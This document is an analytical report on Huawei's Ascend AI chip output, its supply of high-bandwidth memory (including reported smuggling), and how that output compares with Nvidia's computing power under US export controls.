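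Some of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in Huawei's chips may be smuggled. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarizes an investigation by The Information, a technology news site. American rules ban exports of HBM by itself, but whether a finished package can be exported depends on its processor. So one smuggler designs processors too weak for data centers. Packaging firms elsewhere in Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to them and ship the packages to Hong Kong, and couriers carry them into mainland China in luggage and car trunks. Workshops there heat the packages, remove the memory and discard the processors. Many of the memory stacks crack or warp on the way.

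The Information relied on anonymous dealers and could not say how much memory arrives this way. Samsung and SK Hynix told the publication that they comply with the rules. A broker in Shenzhen said a unit of HBM3E, a newer generation, cost several hundred dollars a year ago and now costs about $4,000. If that is right, the four stacks in one of Huawei's better 2026 chips could cost $16,000, against the roughly $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the whole chip. Buyers would be unlikely to pay such prices if they could get the memory they need from CXMT.

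Estimates of smuggling also depend on the price. Epoch AI estimated how much HBM two Samsung distributors allegedly smuggled by dividing their unusual revenue by $15 per gigabyte, which fits the old price of several hundred dollars for a 24-gigabyte stack. At the new price, the same revenue would buy less than a tenth as much memory. Epoch AI calls its estimate highly speculative.

### A chip designed around the shortage

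Huawei's main response was to build a chip without HBM, the 950PR. It has the same processor dies as its sister chip, the 950DT, which uses HBM and can move 4 terabytes of data per second. The 950PR can move 1.6 terabytes per second, half as much as the older 910C. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something close to LPDDR, the cheaper memory in phones and laptops, which CXMT makes in large quantities. It bases this partly on a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the dies to be HBM.

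Slow memory does less harm during prefill, the stage when a language model processes the whole question in one pass, than when the model writes its answer. Prefill takes much more arithmetic than writing does for each piece of data the chip fetches from memory. Huawei sells the 950PR for prefill and saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 shows how much Huawei depends on the 950PR:

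| Chip | Memory | Ascends in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million |

Fewer than one in six of these chips would have Chinese HBM. Half would have no HBM at all, which lets Huawei raise its unit count much faster than its supply of good memory, but the unit count doesn't measure how much those chips can do.

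### The published estimates

The lowest estimate for 2025 came from Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary in charge of export controls. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes him as putting Huawei's "production capacity for 2025" at "at or below 200,000" chips. He also warned Congress against a "false sense of security". The Wire China attributes the estimate to Lutnick, but Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports Kessler's testimony of June 12, and he is the only witness on the notice for that day's hearing, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Bureau of Industry and Security FY26 Budget* (2025).

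Bloomberg published figures that September from people familiar with Huawei's plans, and Gulf News carried them in *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. The latest figure comes from Chinese brokerage research, which CFi.CN summarized on November 30, 2026, in *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座*.

| Date | Source | Unit counted | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
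| February 2025 | Financial Times, relayed by TrendForce | Chips made or planned | 200,000 | 400,000 | |
| June 2025 | Kessler | Production capacity in chips | | 200,000 or fewer | |
| 2025 | Nvidia's report, reviewed by The Wire China | Chips sold (2024, 2025); 910Cs made by SMIC (2026) | 200,000–450,000 | 1 million | Over 700,000 by year-end |
| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | Chips shipped (2024, 2025); 910Cs with Chinese HBM (2026) | 507,000 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 |
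| September 2025 | Bloomberg, in Gulf News | Dies, including stock | | Up to 1 million | Up to 1.6 million |
| September 2025 | Bloomberg, in Gulf News | 910C chips only | | About 300,000 | 600,000 |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | Chips made, with parts from any source | | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| 2026 | IDC | Chips shipped in China | | 812,000 | 572,000 (January to June) |
| November 2026 | Brokerages, in CFi.CN | 950PR chips only (target) | | | About 750,000 |

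Confusing dies with chips causes the largest errors. Bloomberg's figure of 1.6 million dies for 2026 amounts to 700,000 chips, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million. Bloomberg's sources expected Huawei to use the dies in 600,000 910Cs, with two dies each, and 100,000 of a new chip with four. Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips would need three million dies. The estimates differ mainly because Huawei now plans to make hundreds of thousands of 950PRs.

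Foreign parts explain some of the other gaps between the estimates. Patel and colleagues counted chips with TSMC dies, and Bloomberg's die counts include dies Huawei already had. Kessler, whose figure Patel and colleagues dismissed as very inaccurate, spoke of production capacity. If he meant what China could make without the stockpiles, his figure could be much lower than Huawei's sales and still be roughly right. But it does not measure how many Ascends Chinese companies could buy in 2025, which is what matters for replacing Nvidia's chips.

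Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis and IDC all have estimates for 2025 of about 800,000 chips. The first two are not fully independent, since they rely on much of the same information about stockpiles, but IDC reached a similar number by counting shipments. Bloomberg's figures imply about 700,000 chips, if Huawei used 600,000 of its million dies for 300,000 910Cs and the rest for single-die 910Bs.

Nvidia's million is higher, but its borrowed estimates, some of them from SemiAnalysis, are no additional evidence.

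### Did output fall in 2026?

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei's output would drop in 2026 unless smugglers brought in more high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They expected CXMT to make about two million stacks of HBM, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. They wrote that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends without more foreign HBM.

IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips for the first half of 2026, already about twice what SemiAnalysis had thought Chinese memory could support in the whole year. Patel and colleagues had considered whether Huawei would use slower memory, but rejected the idea because such chips would not suit the leading models or large-scale inference. Huawei built the 950PR with slower memory anyway. Its stock of foreign HBM also seems to have lasted longer than they expected.

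Their forecast for HBM itself was much closer, almost matching Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026. Excluding the 950PRs, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 750,000 Ascends in 2026, slightly fewer than the 800,000 it made in 2025, all of which used HBM.

Even Epoch AI's total for 2026 now looks somewhat high. It matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends, but Huawei would have to ship more than 900,000 of them in the second half, over 60 percent more than in the first. Huawei was counting on 320,000 950DTs for part of that, but according to CFi.CN, the brokerages expect it to supply the 950DT in quantity only at the end of 2026 or in early 2027. If nearly all of those chips slip into 2027, the 2026 total comes to about 1.2 million.

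The brokerages' figure of 750,000 950PRs agrees with Epoch AI's, but both probably come from Huawei's own plan, which Tom's Hardware reported earlier in the year. The brokerages also say that capacity rather than demand is limiting Huawei, which fits Xu's admission in September.

If Epoch AI is right about the 950PR's memory, an HBM shortage can't be limiting production of the chip. The limit could be N+3 wafers, packaging or even ordinary memory, which is scarce worldwide. Epoch AI acknowledges that its projections, which are based on memory supply, are upper bounds if dies or packaging run short before HBM does.

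### Memory supply to 2030

Huawei's next chips will each need more memory. The company plans to launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). CFi.CN reports that the 960DT will have 288 gigabytes of memory, twice as much as the larger version of the 950DT, so the same amount of HBM will supply half as many chips. Stan reports that Huawei has told some customers the 960DT will run largely on restricted memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix, and has asked some of them to find it themselves.

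Epoch AI bases its estimate of Chinese HBM supply on SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will go from 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI adjusts this because CXMT reaches each rate only in December, so it processes far fewer wafers over the year than that rate suggests, and because a memory wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished Ascend. These adjustments cut the 2026 estimate from nearly a million 950DTs with Chinese memory to 240,000. Multiplying CXMT's year-end monthly capacity by twelve would therefore greatly overestimate Huawei's output.

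Epoch AI also expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to shrink from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028, as Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and others compete for it. Even so, it expects Nvidia's lead in usable HBM to narrow, from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, counting only Chinese-made memory for Huawei.

In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario, China's memory makers would process two million wafers a month by the end of 2030, well above the 1.4 million that some analysts forecast, and use 30 percent of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Epoch AI assumes that an Ascend will carry 384 gigabytes of memory by then, four times as much as the smaller 950DT, so much of the additional memory would go toward more memory per chip rather than more chips. The scenario works out to between 3 and 4.5 million Ascends in 2030. Epoch AI describes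 this calculation as far rougher than its others.

Huawei could also change how it makes HBM. Faisal (2026) reported in *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* that the company will present its own design at a chip conference in San Francisco in February 2027. The design has twice as many data connections as the latest Korean memory, so each stack could send data to a processor faster. Whether it would give Huawei more stacks is less clear, because Huawei's method bonds five whole wafers together, so the factory can't pick out the good dies first. If 90 percent of the dies in each layer worked and every stack needed all five, only 59 percent of the stacks would work.

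CXMT could also expand faster than these forecasts assume. Patel and colleagues reported that it had stockpiled years' worth of machinery in 2024 and could still buy advanced Japanese equipment to make the vertical connections through a stack. They thought CXMT could use older, slower stacking machines in place of some newer ones it lacked, without adding much to its costs.

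## How much computing power those chips supply

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, about a quarter of the 5.9 million AI chips it expects from Nvidia. But the average Nvidia chip does several times as many calculations per second as any Ascend, so analysts need a common unit to work out how many Ascends would replace a withheld Nvidia chip.

### Counting in H100s

The usual unit is the H100-equivalent. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. It has the same rated arithmetic as the H200 but less memory. The conversion is

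*H100-equivalents = number of chips × (rated speed of the chip ÷ rated speed of an H100)*

Rated speed is the number of calculations per second that the manufacturer lists. It depends on how many bits each number has, because a chip works faster on shorter, less precise numbers. Epoch AI compares most chips on 8-bit numbers. An H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion of these calculations per second and the Ascend 950 at about 1,000 trillion, so the Ascend 950 counts as 0.51 of an H100. The older 910C can't handle this 8-bit format directly, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's total for 2026 implies that a 910C counts as about 0.79 of an H100.

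| Chip | Ascends in 2026 | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| 950DT | 320,000 | 0.51 | 160,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | 0.59 on average | 880,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 5.9 million chips have as much computing power as about 23 million H100s, or 3.9 H100s per chip. Huawei would supply less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, because it makes a quarter as many chips and each has less than a sixth of the computing power. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, the figure would be no more than 6 percent.

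The 910C makes up 29 percent of the Ascends in the table but 39 percent of the computing power. Once Huawei runs out of the foreign memory used in the 910C, its newer, less powerful chips will have to make up for the lost computing power before they can raise the total. If the 950DTs are delayed until 2027, as Chinese brokerages expect, the total for 2026 drops to about 720,000 H100-equivalents.

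Epoch AI's method also favors the 910C. If a developer runs a model in 8-bit numbers on an H100 but has to use 16-bit numbers on a 910C, the 910C runs at about 40 percent of the H100's speed, rather than 79 percent.

A chip's rated speed is the upper limit of its performance. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, cites measurements by DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed about 60 percent as well as an H100, though its rated arithmetic is about 80 percent of the H100's. If every Ascend lost as much, Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents would amount to about 670,000 in practice. This is a rough guess because DeepSeek measured only one chip, and Huawei has since changed the design. Much of the loss probably comes from software, which Huawei can improve without making more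 chips.

### How the ranking changes with the measure

The table below compares three Huawei Ascend chips with three Nvidia chips. The B300 is one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which it can't sell to China. Arithmetic performance is in TPP, the score regulators use. The Ascend prices are converted to dollars from the yuan prices in Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). The B300 price is Epoch AI's estimate.

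| Chip | Arithmetic (TPP) | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | about 12,500 | 128 | 3.2 | over $16,000 |
| Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 128 | 1.6 | about $12,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 96 or 144 | 4.0 | over $37,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 96 | 4.0 | not published |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 141 | 4.8 | not published |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 288 | 8.0 | about $40,000 |

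The B300 does arithmetic nearly seven times as fast as a 950 but has only twice the memory bandwidth of a 950DT. The H20 is the slowest of the six chips at arithmetic, with less than a third of the 950PR's speed, but it has two and a half times the 950PR's memory bandwidth.

If a model has to read 40 gigabytes from memory for each fragment of its answer, a chip serving one user could write at most 40 fragments per second if it is a 950PR, 100 if it is an H20 or a 950DT, 120 if it is an H200 and 200 if it is a B300. The 950PR would read a long question over three times as fast as the H20, because arithmetic speed is the limit for that task. In practice, a chip serves many users at once and shares each reading of the memory among them, so arithmetic speed matters more than in this example.

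A chip's speed also depends on how many bits are in the numbers it works on. Unlike the H200, the 950 can work on 4-bit numbers. Running a model that way, it does about 2,000 trillion calculations per second, roughly what an H200 does in 8-bit numbers. This extra speed doesn't show up in TPP, which multiplies speed by the number of bits. For a developer who can use 4-bit numbers, the 950 is more than twice as fast as the 910C, even though its TPP is lower. McGuire notes the lower TPP and suggests that Huawei may be struggling to make advanced chips, which may be right.

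By September, Huawei was quoting customers more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT. At that price, a buyer gets about half as much bandwidth per dollar as from a B300, and less than a sixth as much arithmetic. Epoch AI had assumed that a 950DT would sell for half the price of a B300. At that assumed price of $20,000, the two chips would offer the same bandwidth per dollar, and the B300 would offer 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar.

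The older 910C still comes close to the B300 on bandwidth per dollar, even after its price rose from about 90,000 yuan to more than 110,000 yuan during the year. Nvidia doesn't publish a price for the H200, but the chip would offer more bandwidth per dollar than the 950DT at any price below about $45,000.

Huawei's total output looks somewhat better when measured by memory bandwidth. An H100 moves 3.35 terabytes per second, so the 1.5 million Ascends have the combined bandwidth of about 1.15 million H100s. That is between 5 and 6 percent of Nvidia's total, based on Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia. The choice of measure can determine whether a particular Ascend replaces a particular Nvidia chip, but Huawei's total output remains far below Nvidia's on either measure.

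### Linking weaker chips together

A large AI model runs on many chips at once, so Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia's comparable system, the NVL72, puts 72 chips in one rack. The CloudMatrix's rated computing speed is about a quarter higher than that of an NVL72 with B300s, and its total memory bandwidth is about twice as high. But it uses more than five times as many chips, and Huawei can't make enough of them.

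Network speed matters because chips working on the same job sit idle while they wait for one another's results. Each chip in Nvidia's NVL72 rack can send 0.9 terabytes per second to the others, compared with 0.4 in Huawei's CloudMatrix. In both systems, all the chips can send at full speed at the same time. But when a job needs more chips than one Nvidia rack holds, data between racks travels over a slower network, at 0.1 terabytes per second per chip. Chips sharing a 200-chip job can therefore exchange data faster on a CloudMatrix than across three Nvidia racks.

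Huawei's approach works well for "mixture-of-experts" models, which have many specialized parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each fragment of text. Spreading the experts over more chips gives each chip fewer to store and run, which helps if the chips are weak. The messages between chips are also tiny (96 percent are two bytes long, by Huawei's account), so the number of messages a chip can handle matters more than how much data its connection can carry.

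Huawei planned a much larger system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which it announced in 2025 with 8,192 chips. At that size it can't give every chip a full-speed path to every other. Epoch AI describes a hierarchy in which 64 chips share a rack, 16 racks form a group of 1,024, and another layer of switches joins eight groups. Huawei advertises about 1 terabyte per second per chip in each direction, but that is the rate at which a chip can put data into the network. Data going to a distant chip passes through shared links that may be congested. Software can keep most of the traffic between nearby chips, but only for some jobs.

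World Energy reports that Huawei's Eric Xu said the company's Atlas 950 has 56.8 times as many chips as Nvidia's NVL144 and 6.7 times the computing power. Nvidia was then counting each die as a chip and has since renamed the system NVL72. If packaged chips are counted instead, the Atlas 950 has about 114 times as many, so each Nvidia chip supplies as much computing power as about 17 Ascends.

Large systems also need more switches, cables and optical modules, the parts that turn electrical signals into light and back. This equipment uses power, and it fails more often than the parts in a single rack. Huawei (2026) says its new optical parts replace 48,000 ordinary modules in a system of 4,096 chips and save more than 550 kilowatts. With ordinary modules, then, such a system would need almost 12 modules and at least 134 watts per AI chip just to move data. Huawei also claims that the new parts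 double the time the system runs without a fault and keep it available 99.8 percent of the time, which would still leave about 17 hours of downtime a year.

Nobody outside Huawei can yet say how well its largest systems work. Huawei doesn't publish the connection speed between distant chips, and Epoch AI found too few results from real workloads to conclude that the networking makes up for the weaker processors. Morgan Stanley's Charlie Chan is more optimistic, writing that the "effective gap is narrowing" because of better packaging, networks and software, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). He could be right about Huawei's systems. Networking lets Huawei use its chips more efficiently, but it can't raise their combined rated computing power above 880,000 H100-equivalents.

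### What Huawei announced in September 2026

At its annual conference in Shanghai on September 17, Huawei introduced the Atlas 960E SuperPoD, a system of up to 4,096 Ascend 960s. The chips communicate through the new optical parts, which sit a few centimeters from each chip and send data as light instead of through copper. Huawei rates the whole system at 8 quintillion 8-bit calculations per second. That is about 1,950 trillion per chip, almost exactly the speed of an H100. In 2027, the Ascend 960 would match the speed of a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

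Xinhua's *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026) describes 4,096 chips as an increase from a previous maximum of 1,024. These figures are hard to reconcile with Huawei's 2025 plans for 8,192 chips in the Atlas 950 and 15,488 in the Atlas 960. Huawei may have scaled back its systems, or Xinhua may have counted one 1,024-chip group as a complete Atlas 950. Either way, the system Huawei launched has about a quarter of the chips it had planned for the 960 generation.

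Memory may limit how many of these systems Huawei can build. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that a full system has one petabyte of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), enough for about 10,000 of the smaller 950DT chips.

Huawei also said it could connect several of these systems into a cluster of up to a million chips. A million Ascend 960s would have more computing power than all the Ascends Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. A million is the number of chips the network could support, and Huawei has not said it will make enough to fill such a cluster.

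The sales figures are better evidence of progress. Huawei (2025) reports that the company had shipped just over 300 of its 910C systems to more than 20 customers by September 2025. AsiaOne reported that a year later David Wang, Huawei's rotating chairman, put the total at more than 1,000 systems and 370 customers. If each had the full 384 chips, a thousand systems would supply about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Wang gave no breakdown by size, so the total may be lower. Systems with the newer 950 chip had also entered commercial use. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reports that Huawei planned to start renting out clusters of them in China on September 30 and abroad on November 30.

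### The roadmap

Huawei promises to roughly double computing power with each generation. ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) puts the release of the Ascend 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. Epoch AI expects the 970 to be the first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024, so Huawei would be about four years behind.

Epoch AI also projected that Nvidia's lead per chip would grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times by 2027. The 17.5 figure matches a comparison between Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, and Huawei's Ascend 950, since Epoch AI did not expect the Ascend 960 until the end of 2027. Huawei has now moved the training version of the 960, the 960DT, forward by three quarters (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). If the 960DT arrives in the first quarter of 2027, Rubin's lead will be about 9 times, which is about half of what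 Epoch AI projected but still wider than the lead of Nvidia's B300 over the 950.

Huawei has few ways to improve its chips faster. The process SMIC uses for the 950 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Rubin. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to be only about 20 percent denser, so most of the promised doubling must come from putting more silicon in each package, with either bigger dies or more of them.

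Putting more silicon in each chip helps a buyer who wants a faster chip but adds much less to China's total supply of computing power. A chip with twice as much silicon uses about twice as much of SMIC's output, so the computing power from each wafer hardly changes. If Huawei uses bigger dies, the yield also falls.

Huawei's longer-term plan is LogicFolding, which stacks layers of processor circuits. Epoch AI does not expect an Ascend chip to use LogicFolding until 2030, and expects Nvidia to stack denser circuits in 2028.

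These performance limits matter more as Chinese memory production grows. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia gets 2.7 times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte of memory. Combined with Nvidia's 73-fold lead in usable HBM, this makes Nvidia's output almost 200 times what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. By 2028 the memory gap shrinks to 11 times, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so the total gap only halves, to about 100 times.

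Even in Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, far fewer than the nearly 100 million Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. But 12 million would be more than 13 times Huawei's 2026 output, a large increase for Chinese buyers.

### The Council on Foreign Relations comparison

In an analysis responding to Trump's decision on the H200, McGuire estimated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

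His median scenario for Huawei followed the highest published production estimates, and his high scenario doubled them. The table below converts his chip counts into computing power using Epoch AI's rates.

| Scenario | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents | Chips in 2027 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 500,000 910Cs and 500,000 950s | 650,000 | 2 million 950s | 1 million |
| High | 1 million 910Cs and 1 million 950s | 1.3 million | 4 million 950s | 2 million |

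Three million H200s amount to three million H100-equivalents. That is well above Huawei's output for a year in either scenario, and close to the high scenario's total for 2026 and 2027 combined. Epoch AI's later estimate of 880,000 for 2026 falls between the two scenarios. McGuire's conclusion therefore doesn't depend on a low estimate of Huawei's production.

McGuire's estimate shows how much computing power a generous American policy could supply if Beijing accepted the chips. It assumes that three million H200s reach China, and far fewer did. ByteDance and Tencent had each received 10,000 by August, according to *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026). Those 20,000 chips equal about 2 percent of Huawei's estimated output for the year.

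McGuire also compared only Nvidia and Huawei. Other Chinese designers add to China's supply, though perhaps not by much. He calculated that 300,000 of Cambricon's best chips would provide about 12 percent as much computing power as Huawei's 2025 output in his high scenario.

### Comparing Huawei with what China would have bought

McGuire and Epoch AI compare Huawei's production with Nvidia's worldwide production. That comparison is useful for judging whether China can match American computing power or whether Huawei can compete abroad. It is little help in judging whether Huawei can replace the Nvidia chips that China lost, because China was never going to buy all of Nvidia's output. Huawei could supply 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia and still meet most Chinese demand if that demand were small enough.

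Before the export controls, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue from China, according to McGuire. If China received the same share of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, it would get between 4.6 and 5.8 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's entire output would be 15 to 19 percent of that, well short of the half it would need to show that the controls mainly hand it the market. The calculation is crude, since a share of revenue isn't a share of computing power and China might have bought a smaller share as American spending on AI soared. But China's share would have to fall below 8 percent before Huawei's entire output could match half of it.

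McGuire reports that American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centers as their Chinese competitors. He blames the difference on China's lack of chips, but it could also mean that Chinese companies want less computing power because they expect to earn less from AI. Huawei's chip prices support McGuire's explanation. According to The Straits Times, Huawei raised them sharply in 2026 and still couldn't meet demand, although the rising cost of memory accounts for some of the increase.

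The comparison also depends on which chip Washington withholds. A million H20s can do only as much arithmetic as 150,000 H100s, which Huawei could match with about 190,000 910Cs. Matching the H20s' memory bandwidth would take 1.25 million 910Cs. The critics' first premise is therefore fairly strong for the H20 if buyers need arithmetic, but weak if they mainly need fast memory for running models.

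How much computing power H200s would supply depends on how many the two governments allow. Washington's licenses allow up to 100,000 for each approved company, James reported, with most of the chips to stay outside mainland China. If all ten companies used their full allowance, they would receive a million H200s, more than Huawei's total output measured in H100-equivalents. Beijing was considering a total of less than 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

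Huawei's estimated output for 2026 has the rated arithmetic speed of 880,000 H100s. An H200 has the same rated arithmetic speed as an H100, so if 600,000 H200s reached Chinese companies, they would equal about 68 percent of Huawei's output. A shipment of 80,000 to 96,000 would equal 9 to 11 percent. Measured by memory bandwidth, the shares would be about 75 percent and 10 to 12 percent. If all Ascends fall as far short of their rated speed as the 910C did in DeepSeek's tests, the 600,000 H200s would equal about 90 percent of Huawei's output.

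If Washington withheld the 600,000 H200s, Huawei would have to make about 600,000 extra Ascend 950s to replace half of their computing power. That would raise its chip output for the year 40 percent above what Epoch AI expects. Replacing half of the smaller shipment's computing power would take 80,000 to 95,000 extra chips, an increase of about 6 percent.

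## What Chinese buyers choose when they can

Letting Nvidia back into China would take sales from Huawei only if Chinese companies chose Nvidia's chips. Culpium's *Steelmanning Trump's Backflip on Nvidia Sales to China*, an opinion piece that opposes the sales, sets out the case that they would. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are private companies that need the best hardware to compete in AI, so on this view they turn to Huawei only when they can't get Nvidia's chips.

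There is plenty of evidence about what these companies want, but it is hard to interpret because they have been ordering from both suppliers.

### How far each kind of evidence goes

Buyers' statements are the weakest evidence of which chips they prefer. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who supports the controls, points out that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described shortages of computing power. This shows that they want more chips, but not whose chips they want. Chinese executives also have good reason to praise Chinese chips in public, whatever their companies would rather buy.

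Analysts also can't easily measure the shortage from outside. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, one analyst estimated that Chinese companies need about 2.8 million H100-equivalents for the AI work they do. A colleague had counted the chips they use, including smuggled and rented ones, and arrived at 2.7 million. The match suggests that both estimates are reasonable, but it doesn't show that China has enough chips, because the first estimate can easily miss work that companies shelved for lack of chips.

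Orders are better evidence because they commit money, but a company that expects a ban orders early, and one that expects rationing may order more than it needs. Prices show how much the keenest buyers will pay, but not how many others would pay that much. Deliveries depend on what the US and Chinese governments allow, so they are almost no guide to how many chips buyers wanted. According to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong that autumn, while the big internet companies had received around 10,000 each.

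### Orders for Nvidia chips

Nvidia sold an estimated one million H20s in 2024, Gulf News reported. Epoch AI compares roughly a million Nvidia chips legally delivered to China that year with the 200,000 Ascend 910Bs that Huawei reportedly made. The five-to-one ratio partly reflects Huawei's limited production. But Huawei also struggled to sell many of its next chip, the 910C, to large private companies, despite a government campaign for domestic chips, according to a Reuters report in Hong Kong's The Standard.

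Chinese companies rushed to buy H20s in early 2025. Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* reported that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others ordered at least $16 billion worth in the first three months of the year, ahead of a possible American ban. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts China's total H20 imports before the ban at almost $18 billion, with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. Based on the H20's rated speed, that is roughly 1.5 million chips at $12,000 each. At that price, $16 billion would buy 1.3 million H20s, more than Nvidia sold in 2024.

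Nvidia probably delivered less than half of that order. If the million H20s of 2024 cost about $12 billion, only $6 billion of the imports is left for 2025. The companies were also stockpiling, so they ordered more chips than they normally would have in three months. Still, fear of a cutoff first led them to buy more from Nvidia.

After Washington halted H20 sales that April, smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China by July, the Financial Times found. Gray-market demand seemed to fall when Washington lifted the ban that month, according to Epoch AI, so some buyers had apparently been using smuggled Nvidia chips to replace legal ones. ByteDance turned to Huawei. It had bought almost no Ascends in 2025 but planned to spend more than 40 billion yuan ($5.6 billion) on them in 2026. TechNode (2025) attributes this to the halt in H20 supply, which had left ByteDance short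 of computing power, and to fast-growing use of its AI services. This is the clearest case of the shift to Huawei that critics describe, though growing demand might have led ByteDance to buy from Huawei anyway.

Huawei's new chips did not end demand for Nvidia's. *China Firms Order $35 Billion in Nvidia Chips, Reuters Says* (2026) reports that in October 2026, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had more than three million of Nvidia's new RTX Pro 5500 workstation graphics cards on order. At list price, those orders are worth nearly three times the $12 billion Huawei expects to earn from AI chips in the whole year. Nvidia had warned that it might not be able to fill the orders, which gives buyers a reason to inflate them. But even a third of the total would roughly match Huawei's expected AI chip revenue.

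### What buyers pay for Nvidia chips

A public university was willing to pay about four times the price of an Ascend 910C for an H200. On October 21, 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University announced the result of a tender for two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan (about $65,000) each. The H200's rated arithmetic performance is at most 25 percent higher than the 910C's, and its memory bandwidth is 50 percent higher, so the specifications alone don't explain the price. The university may need software that runs only on Nvidia's chips, or it may not have been able to buy a couple of Ascends at the usual price. EconoTimes cautions that the tender result doesn't confirm that the cards were delivered or show where they came from.

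Prices for Nvidia's banned chips rose even more sharply. In June, Chinese traders told the Financial Times that the price of a server with B300 chips had more than doubled in six months, from 4 million yuan (TechNews, *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍*, 2026). By late November, sellers were asking up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price (Ferreira, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, 2026). Even servers with the A100, a five-year-old Nvidia chip, tripled in price to as much as $82,000 (James, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, 2026).

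James attributes the price increase to a crackdown on smuggling and a freeze at Chinese customs, so it doesn't prove that demand grew. It does suggest that many buyers did not consider Ascends a good replacement, because switching to them would have held Nvidia prices down. But Ascends were also scarce, which weakens the argument. Huawei's 950PR cost around 50,000 yuan in March, and by September its price had risen by more than half.

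Most of these figures are also asking prices. Nobody knows how many servers sold at $3.4 million, and a few desperate buyers could support such a price.

### Renting Nvidia chips abroad

Chinese companies have been freer to choose their chips in foreign data centers than at home, because a chip used in Malaysia doesn't need Beijing's permission to enter China. Huxiu's *华为芯片接连突破，国产模型四处找货* (2026) describes how much they were renting abroad even as Huawei's share of the Chinese market grew.

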